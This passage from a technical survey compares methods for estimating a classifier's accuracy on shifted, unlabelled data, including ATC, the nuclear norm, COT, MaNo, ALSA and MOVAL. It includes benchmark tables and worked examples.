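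ATC differs so much from the others because half the target confidences lie between 0.45 and 0.68, below the threshold. These five inputs add 29 points to average confidence but nothing to ATC. The five inputs above the threshold add 43.5 points to average confidence and 50 to ATC. From source to target, average confidence falls by 12.6 points, while the share of inputs above the threshold falls by 30.

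The small source sample also leaves the threshold uncertain. Eight source inputs lie above any threshold from 0.60 to just under 0.80, and the resulting estimates range from 70% down to 40%. Thousands of source inputs would narrow this range but would not show which of the three methods is right. That depends on how many target inputs with middling confidence the classifier gets wrong, which cannot be determined from the confidences.

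### How well a source threshold carries over

Garg and colleagues compared the methods with and without temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence. This scaling divides all logits by a number T, chosen on source data, before applying softmax. The table gives some of the methods' mean absolute errors, in percentage points, for a DenseNet. In the last two columns, each class groups several kinds of animal, and the target images show kinds that were absent from training.

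| Method | ImageNet, natural shifts, unscaled | Same, scaled | New kinds of animal, unscaled | Same, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 18.1 | 6.0 | 35.7 | 26.1 |
| Difference of confidences | 8.1 | 5.8 | 31.7 | 25.7 |
| ATC with confidence | 3.9 | 2.2 | 16.2 | 14.5 |
| ATC with negative entropy | 2.1 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 11.4 |

After scaling, average confidence and DoC give almost the same estimate, and they are identical if the scaled source confidence matches the source accuracy. Scaling affects ATC less, and with two classes it has no effect, because scaling preserves the order of the confidences and the threshold moves with them. Scaling can also make estimates worse. On ImageNet corruptions, it raised the error of ATC with negative entropy from 2.6 to 4.9 points.

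Every method's error stays above 10 points when the target contains new kinds of animal. In a related test on these classes, fitting a line to DoC on shifts of the familiar kinds reduced DoC's error on new kinds from 24.4 to 13.3 points, while ATC's error was 10.2 points without any fitting.

Garg and colleagues also proved that ATC estimates target accuracy correctly in a simple model with two classes and two features. One feature always determines the label. The other is a spurious cue that usually agrees with the label in source data but may agree less often in target data. The classifier relies on both, and the cue is misleading on every input that it misclassifies and every input that scores below the threshold.

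For example, suppose the cue misleads on 10% of source inputs and the classifier gets half of those wrong. The source error is then 5%, and ATC sets its threshold so that 5% of source inputs fall below it. If the misleading inputs grow to 60% of the target data, the error and the share below the threshold both rise to 30%. The proof requires the reliable feature to keep its distribution within each class. If that feature's values cover a narrower range in the target data, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

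### Measuring whether predictions spread over the classes

None of these estimates uses the identity of the predicted class. A classifier that confidently labels every image a cat gets a high average confidence, even on a collection with ten equally common animals. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, found that classifiers often assign shifted data to a few classes. For four ImageNet networks, the entropy of the predicted class frequencies had a rank correlation above 0.95 with accuracy on ImageNet-C.

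To capture confidence and spread together, they use the nuclear norm of the prediction matrix P, which has one row of K softmax probabilities for each of the M target inputs. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values σ_1, σ_2, …, which measure how strongly the rows extend along each of several perpendicular directions. Dividing by its largest possible value gives

N = (σ_1 + σ_2 + …) / √(min(M, K) × M).

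If all predictions have confidence 1 and are evenly divided among K classes, the K singular values are each √(M/K) and add up to √(MK), so N is 1. If all predictions have confidence 1 but fall in one class, the only non-zero singular value is √M and N is 1/√K, or 0.58 for three classes. If every output is uniform, N is 1/K, or 0.33 for three classes. The measure therefore falls when predictions become less certain and when they are concentrated in fewer classes.

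The norm helped most where confidence predicted accuracy poorly. For a ResNet-101 that identified 200 bird species, the norm's R² with accuracy over 95 corrupted test sets was 0.987, compared with 0.351 for ATC. However, the norm is a score and does not directly estimate accuracy.

Information maximisation combines the same two properties more directly, by subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. In the experiments by Deng, Suh and colleagues, it ranked datasets almost as well as the nuclear norm.

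Both measures indicate higher accuracy when predictions are spread evenly across classes, so using them assumes that the true classes are about equally common in the target data. Deng, Suh and colleagues tested the effect of class imbalance on ImageNet-C by making some classes rarer. The nuclear norm remained reliable when the rarest class had at least 0.4 times as many images as the most common one. At a ratio of 0.2 or below, it became inaccurate and ATC was more stable. The researchers suggest comparing predictions with the true class frequencies, when these are known, instead of an even spread.

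### Matching predictions to the source class frequencies

Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, build the class frequencies into the estimate itself. Their method, Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), has four steps:

1. Take as many labels as there are target inputs, in the same class proportions as the source data.
2. Set the cost of giving label k to input i at 1 − p_ik, where p_ik is the model's probability of class k for that input.
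3. Assign one label to each input so that the total cost is as small as possible.
4. Use the average cost as the estimated error rate.

The published formula defines the cost as the largest difference between corresponding entries of the softmax output and the label vector, which has a 1 for class k and 0 elsewhere. This equals 1 − p_ik, because the other probabilities add up to 1 − p_ik, so none of them can exceed it.

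Average confidence solves the same minimization problem without the constraint on class proportions, so every input can take its most likely class. Adding a constraint can't make the minimum smaller, so COT never estimates a lower error than average confidence. Lu and colleagues consider this an advantage because error estimates in their experiments were too low much more often than too high.

They trace much of the underestimation to pseudo-label shift, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true class frequencies. If a model assigns 90% of inputs to a class that makes up only 50% of the data, at least 40% of its predictions must be wrong. Pseudo-label shift is therefore a lower bound on the true error. On corrupted CIFAR images, the estimation error of average confidence grew with pseudo-label shift, while that of COT depended on it much less.

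COT also has a guarantee that its estimated error is at least half the pseudo-label shift, provided the source and target data have the same class proportions. The proof treats the estimates as distances between distributions. Average confidence is the distance from the softmax outputs to the predicted labels, and COT is the distance from the softmax outputs to the true class proportions. The pseudo-label shift, which is the distance between the predicted and true labels, cannot exceed the sum of these two distances. Since COT is the larger of the two, it must be at least half the shift.

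The table shows these measures for the toy classifier, assuming all classes are equally common in the source data. The last row is for unshifted points, 28 from class 1 and one from each other class.

| Target data | Accuracy | Average confidence | Nuclear norm N | COT accuracy estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100% | 99.5% | 0.995 | 99.5% |
| Move halfway to the origin | 100% | 90.9% | 0.91 | 90.9% |
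| Move up by 6 | 33% | 96.8% | 0.58 | 36.5% |
| Turn by 120 degrees | 0% | 99.5% | 0.995 | 99.5% |
| Unshifted, classes 28:1:1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.76 | 40.0% |

After the upward shift of 6, the model predicts class 1 for every point. Average confidence hardly changes, but COT has to give 20 of the 30 points a label to which the model assigns low probability, and its estimate comes within about three percentage points of the true value. No measure in the table detects the 120-degree rotation, because the predictions remain confident and evenly spread across the classes.

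In the last row, COT assumes the wrong class frequencies. It has only ten labels of class 1 for 28 points, so it counts 18 correct predictions as errors and underestimates accuracy by 60 percentage points, while average confidence is almost exact. COT therefore needs class proportions in the target to be close to those in the source, even if both are uneven, whereas the nuclear norm works best when the target classes are balanced. In their later comparison, Deng and colleagues used a version of COT with equal class proportions as the reference, which differs from the original method if the source classes are uneven.

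Lu and colleagues also propose COTT, a version with a threshold, because a few very large costs can distort the average. COTT sets the threshold on source data, much as ATC does, and estimates the error as the share of target inputs whose cost exceeds the threshold. It usually improved on COT. Finding the best assignment takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inputs, but *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport* (2023), an earlier paper on the method, reports that batches of 2,000 inputs are enough.

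### A radar detector with drifting predictions

In radar detection, average confidence can fail badly when the predicted class frequencies drift. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, by Zang and colleagues, studies networks that distinguish ships and buoys from sea clutter, the unwanted echoes that waves produce. Clutter changes with the sea, so a network trained on echoes from one hour may misclassify those from another.

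Suppose half the echoes contain a target, but rough seas lead the detector to label 90% of them as clutter. Its confidence is 0.98 for every echo. The accuracy is at most 60%, because at least 40% of the echoes are targets labelled as clutter. Average confidence estimates an accuracy of 98%. COT has to change the label of 40% of the echoes from clutter to target. It counts an error of 0.98 for each of these and 0.02 for each of the rest, so it estimates an accuracy of 59.6%.

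Zang and colleagues used 71 groups of measurements from a coastal radar, recorded over several days, with one class of simulated targets added. They trained each of eight detectors on one group and tested it on the other 70. Their methods POT and TPOT use the same formulas as COT and COTT. Because many test groups had low error rates, they divided the groups into ranges of true error and averaged the mean absolute error over the ranges. The table gives this balanced error in percentage points.

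| Number of classes | Average confidence | DoC | ATC with confidence | POT | TPOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.2 | 31.5 | 27.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 35.8 | 32.5 | 29.5 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 37.0 | 33.7 | 30.4 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 38.3 | 35.1 | 31.8 | 9.5 | 6.2 |

The first three methods did worst when the detector made many errors. Their corrections come from source data, where predicted and true class frequencies agreed, so the corrections contain no information about the later drift.

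The radar results depend on the mix of targets and clutter staying about the same while the clutter itself changes. If a port became busier and the detector correctly found more ships, POT would count some of the additional detections as errors. An operator would then need a separate estimate of how common ships are.

### MaNo: a different normalisation of the logits

COT corrects for the predicted class frequencies but still uses softmax probabilities. In *MANO*, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) argue that softmax magnifies errors in the logits. If a shift raises one logit by 2 above its ideal value, the exponential multiplies that class's weight in the softmax by e², or about 7.4.

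The motivation for using logits is geometric, but only approximate. Without biases, |ℓ_k| / ‖w_k‖ is the distance from the features z to the plane w_k · z = 0. If decision boundaries run through regions with few inputs, points far from them should be less likely to be misclassified. With several classes, however, the prediction changes where the two largest logits tie, not where one of them is zero. In a toy example, a point halfway between classes 1 and 2 has logits (2, 2, −4), so it lies on a decision boundary although none of its logits is zero.

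MaNo has three steps:

1. Compute Φ, the average of −log p_ik over all target inputs and classes. It is large when the softmax outputs are concentrated on few classes.
2. If Φ is above 5, use ordinary softmax. Otherwise replace exp(ℓ) with 1 + ℓ + ℓ²/2, the first three terms of its series, and divide by the sum over classes as usual.
3. With q_ik for the resulting values, compute the score

S = [(sum of q_ik⁴ over all inputs and classes) / (MK)]^(1/4).

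The fourth power gives most of the weight to large values, so the score S rises with confidence. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues show that S⁴ decreases linearly with the average Tsallis entropy, a generalization of Shannon entropy. Unlike the nuclear norm, S doesn't measure how predictions are spread over classes. When every prediction has confidence 1, S equals K^(−1/4), whether the predictions cover every class or only one.

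The shorter series grows more slowly than the exponential and so limits the effect of a logit that is much too high, but adding the same constant to all logits now changes the result. The polynomial also rises as a logit falls below −1, so logits of −6 and 4 both get the value 13. In their implementation, Xie, Odonnat and colleagues subtract the smallest value before normalising, which keeps the results non-negative but does not restore the order of the logits.

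Two image collections illustrate why MaNo switches between formulas. A ResNet-18 was well calibrated on Office-Home, where softmax worked and the short series did not. On PACS, where the same kind of network was poorly calibrated, the reverse was true. However, the switch depends only on how concentrated the outputs are, not on whether the confidence is justified. If a network is very confident and wrong, Φ is high, so MaNo applies ordinary softmax, which magnifies the network's errors.

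On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, MaNo had an average R² of 0.996, compared with 0.995 for the nuclear norm. MaNo's practical advantage there is speed, because it doesn't need a singular value decomposition.

### ALSA: learning where predictions are right

ALSA, by Liu and colleagues, learns from labelled source data which regions of logit space contain correct predictions. It does this with anchors, which are points in logit space that raise or lower the estimated probability of a correct prediction nearby. Each anchor j has a position a_j, a peak value h_j and a number v_j that controls how quickly its influence fades. For an input with logit vector ℓ, the total influence is

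I(ℓ) = sum over j of h_j × exp(−v_j² d(ℓ, a_j)²),

where d is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The estimated probability that the prediction is right is 1 / (1 + exp(−I)).

The procedure has four steps:

1. Place anchors at the logits of randomly chosen source inputs, with a positive peak if the prediction was right and a negative one if it was wrong.
2. Adjust all positions, peaks and fading rates to predict which held-out source predictions are correct, and stop when the average estimate matches the source accuracy.
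3. Compute the probability for every target input. If the influence is too weak, use 1/K, the accuracy of a random guess.
4. Average the probabilities over the target data.

Without the third step, an influence of zero would give a probability of 50%, even in a problem with a hundred classes. The step is a cautious choice, since a prediction can still be correct when its logit vector is unfamiliar.

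Anchors can represent differences that a single threshold cannot, as in the bird example, where one class needed a higher confidence than the other before its predictions became reliable. But ALSA also loses information from the logits, because the cosine discards the length of the logit vector. ALSA assigns the same probability to the toy logits (4, −2, −2) and (2, −1, −1), which point in the same direction, although their confidences are 0.995 and 0.91. It does distinguish (4, −2, −2) from (10, 4, 4), which softmax maps to the same output.

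Liu and colleagues report the following mean absolute errors in percentage points. The citation network contains scientific papers that the models had to classify by subject, and the data shift over time.

| Target data | Average confidence | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 6.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 9.5 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.6 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
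| Amazon reviews, new subpopulation | 3.7 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Office-31 | 38.7 | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |
| Citation network | 9.1 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 1.3 |

ALSA is less accurate than ATC on the three standard image benchmarks in the first rows, but much more accurate on the other three datasets. It was the only method compared whose errors stayed below 10 points on every dataset. This makes it attractive when the kind of shift is unknown, but it still assumes that a direction in logit space that was reliable on source data remains reliable on target data, and the 120-degree turn violates that assumption completely.

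### Correcting each class separately

Networks trained on class-imbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. A single correction for all classes can make average confidence match overall source accuracy without removing either bias, and the two biases stop cancelling out when the mix of predicted classes changes.

MOVAL, which Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, introduce, gives each predicted class its own parameter. For temperature scaling this is a temperature T_j, for ATC a threshold t_j, and for DoC an offset

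d_j = (average source confidence on inputs predicted as class j) − (share of those predictions that are right).

The corrected confidence of a target input with predicted class j is c_i − d_j.

In the earlier example, suppose the six highest source confidences belong to predictions of a common class, five of them right, and the other four to predictions of a rare class, three of them right. Source accuracy is still 80%, but the classifier is overconfident by 11.8 points on the common class and underconfident by 5 points on the rare one. In the target data, suppose the four highest confidences belong to the common class and the other six to the rare one. Subtracting each class's offset gives an estimate of 70.8%, compared with 67.4% for ordinary DoC. The estimate is higher because the target contains more predictions of the rare class, on which the classifier was underconfident.

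Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues tested class-specific parameters on networks trained with class-imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on networks that classify skin lesions. Averaged over the three tasks and four confidence scores, these parameters reduced ATC's error from 4.4 to 3.5 points. With temperature scaling before ATC, the error fell from 4.5 to 2.9 points, while DoC's error fell only from 10.4 to 9.8.

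The full method also averages the corrected probabilities from three estimators, which can use scores other than confidence, such as entropy or the energy score, log(exp(ℓ_1) + … + exp(ℓ_K)). Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy score but not the softmax outputs. Estimators based on different scores make partly different errors, so averaging them can reduce the overall error.

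The evaluation covered six tasks and 6,572 test settings, including segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of a medical scan. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues report 43% lower estimation error on real-world classification. This matches the skin-lesion task, where the average error over seven collections from other institutions was 6.9 points for ATC with temperature scaling and 3.9 for the ensemble. That version of ATC uses ordinary confidence. Replacing confidence with energy, with one threshold for all classes, reduced the error to 4.9 points, and the ensemble's error is about 20% lower than that.

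Segmentation benefits more because most pixels are background, so a single correction mainly reflects how well the network recognises background. The F1 score combines the share of diseased pixels that the network finds with the share of its findings that are correct. The ensemble reduced the error in estimating this score from 7.1 to 3.4 points on two-dimensional heart scans and from 16.1 to 7.7 points on three-dimensional brain and prostate scans.

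Class-specific parameters require enough source examples of each class. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues recommend about 60 per class for stable results. When some classes have fewer, they propose sharing parameters among classes with similar numbers of predictions. The ensemble also requires choosing which estimators to combine, and they used different combinations for different tasks and metrics.

Correcting each class separately makes the estimate less sensitive to changes in class frequency, but does not eliminate that sensitivity. When the target data contained only the two rarest classes of CIFAR-10, the average error fell from 27.0 to 21.7 points, which is still too large for most decisions. The correction parameters come from source data, so they can be wrong when a severe shift changes how confidence relates to correctness within a class. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues therefore advise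 users to compare the estimates from different scores. Large disagreement suggests a more serious shift than a change of scanner or hospital, in which case manual review or a small labelled sample from the target data is needed.

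## How well the estimates track accuracy on benchmarks

Most of the results so far come from papers that each promote one method. In 2025, Deng, Tu and colleagues compared twelve measures under the same conditions. For one fixed model at a time, they checked how well a straight line relates each measure to true accuracy across many test sets. All twelve measures use logits or softmax outputs, so the comparison doesn't cover feature distances or the Dispersion Score.

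Average confidence, average entropy, the average energy score, ATC, DoC and MaNo reflect confidence. Class entropy and the class transport distance reflect only how predictions spread over the classes. Class entropy is the entropy of the average prediction, and the class transport distance is the share of predictions that would have to change class to make all classes equally common. The nuclear norm, COT, information maximisation and SoftmaxCorr reflect both confidence and spread. SoftmaxCorr is the cosine similarity between the matrix PᵀP/M, where P holds the softmax outputs, and a diagonal matrix of expected class frequencies.

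### Twelve output-based measures

Deng, Tu and colleagues used 95 test sets each from CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C and a corrupted version of CUB-200, a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. They used 30 more from ImageNet-3D, with blur, fog and flash that vary with the depth of the scene. They tested three networks on CIFAR-10, three on CUB-200 and five on ImageNet. The table gives the average R² for seven of the measures.

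| Measure | CIFAR-10-C | CUB-200 | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-3D | Published overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.891 | 0.772 | 0.876 | 0.956 | 0.863 |
| ATC | 0.902 | 0.761 | 0.859 | 0.985 | 0.891 |
| MaNo | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.814 | 0.934 | 0.882 |
| Class transport distance | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.931 | 0.875 | 0.935 |
| Information maximisation | 0.990 | 0.953 | 0.875 | 0.958 | 0.964 |
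| COT | 0.986 | 0.956 | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.971 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.992 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.975 | 0.984 |

Some of the published overall averages don't match the sixteen individual results they summarise. For example, the individual results average 0.884 for average confidence and 0.937 for information maximisation. The nuclear norm ranks first and COT second with either set of averages.

A few networks account for much of the gap between the confidence measures and the nuclear norm. On ImageNet-C, ATC had an R² of only 0.409 for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, while the nuclear norm reached 0.967. Over the other four networks, ATC averaged 0.972 and the nuclear norm 0.985. Combining confidence with spread did not guarantee a high R² on ConvNeXt, where information maximisation reached only 0.449.

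The architecture alone does not explain this failure, because ATC had an R² of 0.982 for the same ConvNeXt on ImageNet-3D and 0.976 on ImageNet-C for a ConvNeXt trained on image-caption pairs. The failure seems to depend on a particular combination of network, training and shift, which is hard to foresee without labels.

On ImageNet-3D the order reversed, and ATC beat the nuclear norm for all five networks, though its average lead was only 0.01. The better argument for the nuclear norm is that its lowest R² in the sixteen tests was 0.964, compared with 0.944 for COT and 0.409 for ATC. Someone who cannot check an estimate has good reason to prefer the more consistent measure, even if another sometimes does better.

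### When some classes are rare

These results come from test sets with balanced or nearly balanced classes. To test the effect of imbalance, Deng, Tu and colleagues made versions of ImageNet-C in which class sizes fall exponentially from the most common class to the rarest. They used a ViT and set the ratio of the rarest class's size to the most common class's size to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. They still fitted the lines relating scores to accuracy on the balanced sets, so a measure could predict accuracy well only if the imbalanced sets stayed close to its line.

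Class entropy and the class transport distance failed at every ratio. The nuclear norm again remained useful down to a ratio of 0.4, as did the other three combined measures. Average confidence and DoC tracked accuracy at all five ratios.

A simple calculation shows why mild class imbalance does little harm to COT's estimates when the reference assumes equally common classes. Suppose a classifier with 1,000 classes is always right and fully confident. COT should estimate its error as zero, but the estimate equals the share of labels that would have to change to make the classes equally common. If class sizes fall exponentially, that share is 3% when the smallest class is 0.8 times the size of the largest, 11% at 0.4 times, 19% at 0.2 and 27% at 0.1.

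Average confidence avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on which class the model predicts. But the ViT was trained on roughly balanced classes. Accuracy is harder to estimate for networks trained on imbalanced data, because their overconfidence differs between common and rare classes.

### New tests of the feature-based scores

The main evidence on further datasets for the Dispersion Score and the Fréchet distance comes from the comparison tables in the GdScore and MaNo papers. These papers are not independent checks, because Renchunzi Xie is the first author of both and of the paper that introduced the Dispersion Score. On CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C, the later tables repeat the original R² values to three decimals. They probably reuse the old measurements, in which case only the other datasets add evidence.

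The next table averages the R² values that Xie, Odonnat and colleagues report in the MaNo paper for ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and a wider ResNet-50. The four subpopulation collections group ImageNet classes into broader ones, and their test images show kinds of object absent from training. For Entity-13 and Nonliving-26, the published averages for the Dispersion Score and ProjNorm are swapped, so the table averages the individual networks' results instead.

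| Shift and dataset | Dispersion Score | Fréchet distance | Average confidence | Nuclear norm | MaNo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption: ImageNet-C | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Subpopulation: Entity-13 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Subpopulation: Entity-30 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Subpopulation: Living-17 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subpopulation: Nonliving-26 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
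| Natural: PACS | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Natural: Office-Home | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Natural: DomainNet | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Natural: cell images (RxRx1) | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The Dispersion Score still tracks accuracy well on ImageNet-C, but average confidence tracks it better. The Dispersion Score's original lead over confidence-based methods on TinyImageNet-C does not extend to this larger benchmark. Both feature-based scores track accuracy fairly well on the subpopulation sets. But these sets also contain corruptions at five severities, so much of the variation in accuracy may come from noise and blur rather than from the unfamiliar kinds of object.

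Later work did not reproduce the Dispersion Score's original results on natural shifts. The first paper reported an average R² of 0.855 on PACS and 0.853 on Office-Home, but later work found 0.34 and 0.43. For Office-31, the GdScore paper by Xie, Odonnat and colleagues reports 0.622, down from the original 0.836.

The most likely reason the Dispersion Score did worse in the GdScore paper is feature normalisation. Xie, Wei and colleagues had scaled the features to length one for their tests on natural shifts, but the formula in the GdScore paper leaves out this step. The results of the competing methods hardly changed between the papers. Rotation prediction, for instance, has the same average rank correlations on PACS and Office-Home in both.

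The missing feature normalisation matters because Xie, Odonnat and colleagues trained a separate network on each image source in Office-31 and Office-Home. The fitted line pools several networks, whose raw Dispersion Scores are not comparable, so the R² values for these collections do not purely measure how well a score tracks one fixed model's accuracy. Normalising the features is advisable when using the Dispersion Score on such data, although no separate group has yet confirmed the higher figures in this setting.

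The Fréchet distance tracked accuracy much better on some natural collections than on others. In the GdScore paper, its average R² was 0.07 on Office-31 but 0.984 on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from different hospitals. The Dispersion Score's average R² on Camelyon17 was only 0.334, with 0.992 for ResNet-18 and practically zero for the two larger networks. The Camelyon17 figures mean little on their own. The rank correlations for individual networks are all 0.5 or 1, as expected from only three test sets, and a line through three points can fit well by chance.

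*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) independently tested how well the Dispersion Score ranks many models by accuracy on each dataset, rather than how well it tracks a single model's accuracy. The score's average rank correlation with accuracy was 0.903 on CIFAR-10-C, 0.772 on PACS and 0.563 on DomainNet.

### Correlation and absolute error

Even when R² across corruptions is close to 1, the estimate for the dataset a user cares about can have a large error. Suppose a model has the following scores and accuracies on five corrupted test sets.

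| Corrupted set | Score | True accuracy | Accuracy on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 41% | 40.4% |
| B | 0.6 | 49% | 50.2% |
| C | 0.7 | 61% | 60.0% |
| D | 0.8 | 69% | 69.8% |
| E | 0.9 | 80% | 79.6% |

The fitted line is accuracy = 98 × score − 8.6, with an R² of 0.996. For a set of natural photographs with a score of 0.8 and a true accuracy of 55%, the line predicts 69.8%, almost 15 points too high. The R² doesn't reflect this error because it measures only how well the line fits the five sets used to fit it.

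Adding the natural set to the benchmark would not make the problem much easier to see. R² would still be 0.985 across the natural set and 95 corrupted sets distributed like these five.

Deng, Tu and colleagues address this question with plots in which they fit the lines to corrupted images and mark natural datasets such as sketches, the rebuilt ImageNet test sets and ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual viewpoints. The natural datasets lie close to the line for the nuclear norm, whereas the sketches and ObjectNet lie further from it for ATC and DoC. The plots support the nuclear norm, but Deng, Tu and colleagues give no errors in percentage points, so readers can't tell how large an error to expect.

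Even for datasets like those used in the fit, R² alone does not give the size of the error, which also depends on how much accuracy varies across the test sets. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points, the root mean squared error around the line is 15 × √(1 − R²). This gives 1.9 points for an R² of 0.984, 5.0 for 0.891 and 5.6 for 0.863. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the errors would be one third as large.

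R² also does not reflect some corrections that matter a great deal in practice. For a given model, DoC equals average confidence plus a constant, so a straight line on ordinary axes fits both equally well. Yet adding that constant more than halved the error of the unscaled estimate in Garg and colleagues' experiments on natural ImageNet shifts. The small differences in R² between DoC and average confidence in the 2025 benchmark probably arise because Deng, Tu and colleagues stretch the axes near 0 and 1.

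#### A fitted line on unfamiliar corruptions

The MaNo paper tests absolute error more directly. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues fitted a line for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C, then applied it to ten corruptions not used in the fit. They applied these corruptions first to the original ImageNet validation images and then to the rebuilt test images of ImageNet-V2. The table gives the MAE in percentage points.

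| Score | New corruptions, original images | New corruptions, rebuilt test images |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, with fitted line | 7.9 | 9.3 |
| Dispersion Score | 5.6 | 55.0 |
| Nuclear norm | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| MaNo | 1.8 | 2.4 |

The Dispersion Score's error rose tenfold, while the other errors rose by less than 1.5 points. A change in the images themselves would probably have affected the other scores more. A likelier cause is the number of images, which is 50,000 in each ImageNet-C set but 10,000 in a version of ImageNet-V2. The Dispersion Score grows with the size of the dataset, so a set with the same features but one fifth as many images scores log 5 = 1.61 lower, which is roughly the whole range of scores across ImageNet-C. If this is the explanation, dividing by the number of images would remove most of the error.

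Xie, Odonnat and colleagues also fitted lines to 90% of the datasets in each collection and measured the MAE on the rest. The methods' ranking by MAE did not always match their ranking by R². On DomainNet, average confidence had a lower R² than the nuclear norm (0.67 against 0.81) but also a lower MAE (4.6 points against 7.2). On Office-Home, MaNo had a higher R² than average confidence but also a higher MAE (3.1 points against 1.8). These comparisons rest on very few test points. Office-Home, for example, has only twelve source–target pairs, so the held-out tenth is one or two pairs. The published CIFAR-100 results mostly repeat those for CIFAR-10, so they are best ignored.

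#### Which papers report which yardstick

Papers whose methods produce a percentage usually report absolute error, including those by Guillory et al. and Garg et al. and those on ALSA and MetaEvaluator. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) compares average confidence, DoC, ATC, COT and other methods by MAE on 18 datasets. Zang et al. also plot the error for individual deployments in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*. Most errors of POT, their transport-based estimate, were below 10 points and did not clearly depend on how far the predicted class frequencies had drifted.

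Papers that propose a score tend to report correlations. The main comparisons for the Dispersion Score and GdScore use R² and rank correlation, and the 2025 benchmark by Deng, Tu and colleagues uses only correlations and R². The MaNo paper reports both correlation and mean absolute error (MAE). Correlation is enough to decide which of several datasets to label first, but not to decide whether a model meets a required accuracy, such as 90%.

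R² can mislead even as a measure of correlation. *ODP-Bench* includes a case in which MaNo had an R² of 0.912 but a rank correlation of only 0.475, because a few models with accuracy below 40% dominated the fit. In another case, a score based on energy had an R² of 0.881 but a rank correlation of −0.911, so it followed accuracy closely but in the wrong direction, which R² does not show. Both examples compare models, but when the comparison is across datasets, a few on which a model's accuracy is very low can dominate the fit in the same way.

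### Architecture, shift, number of classes and sample size

Which measure works best can depend on the architecture. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues also tested a ViT and a ConvNeXt on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C, PACS, Office-Home, Entity-13 and Entity-30. The table compares the average of these two networks' individual R² values with the average for the three ResNets on the same six collections.

| Measure | Three ResNets | ViT and ConvNeXt |
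|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Nuclear norm | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| MaNo | 0.95 | 0.91 |

Average confidence goes from last place to a narrow lead on the newer networks. This contradicts the MaNo paper's summary, which puts MaNo ahead on average for those networks too, and differs from the 2025 benchmark, where average confidence had an R² of 0.543 for a ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C. An architecture's name is therefore a poor guide to which measure will work. A user can instead test several measures with the actual network on labelled source data with artificial shifts.

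The type of shift makes a larger and more consistent difference. For the three ResNets, every score in the earlier table does worse on PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet than on ImageNet-C. MaNo loses least, but its advantage depends partly on its cut-off of 5 for switching between softmax and the short series. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues tried six cut-offs with a ResNet-18, and only a cut-off of 5 gave the best result on both PACS and Office-Home. Lowering it to 3 reduced R² on PACS from 0.827 to 0.541, and raising it to 7 reduced R² on Office-Home from 0.926 to 0.777. They offer a probabilistic argument for 5, but a different collection could need another cut-off, and finding it would require labels.

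The number of classes has no clear effect in these tables. The Dispersion Score's R² stayed above 0.96 with 10, 100 and 200 classes and was 0.939 with 1,000. ATC's R² fell to 0.693 on TinyImageNet-C (200 classes) but reached 0.976 on ImageNet-C (1,000 classes). The networks and their training also differed between these tests, so the differences in R² cannot be attributed to the number of classes alone.

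The number of classes can affect MaNo through its cut-off. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues simulated models with random logits between −5 and 5. With more than about 25 classes, 99% of the simulated models exceeded the cut-off, so MaNo would have used softmax for them. Real logits behave differently, and the team's experiments used both formulas on either side of 25 classes. They still suggest making the cut-off depend on the number of classes.

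Sample size affects measures of how predictions spread across classes, even when every prediction is right. Suppose a fully confident and perfectly accurate classifier has 1,000 equally common classes. On 50,000 images with 50 from each class, the normalised nuclear norm is 1. In a random sample of 1,000 images, some classes appear several times and about 370 not at all, and the norm falls to about 0.77. With 10,000 random images it is about 0.99. A line fitted on large, balanced test sets would therefore underestimate accuracy on the 1,000-image sample.

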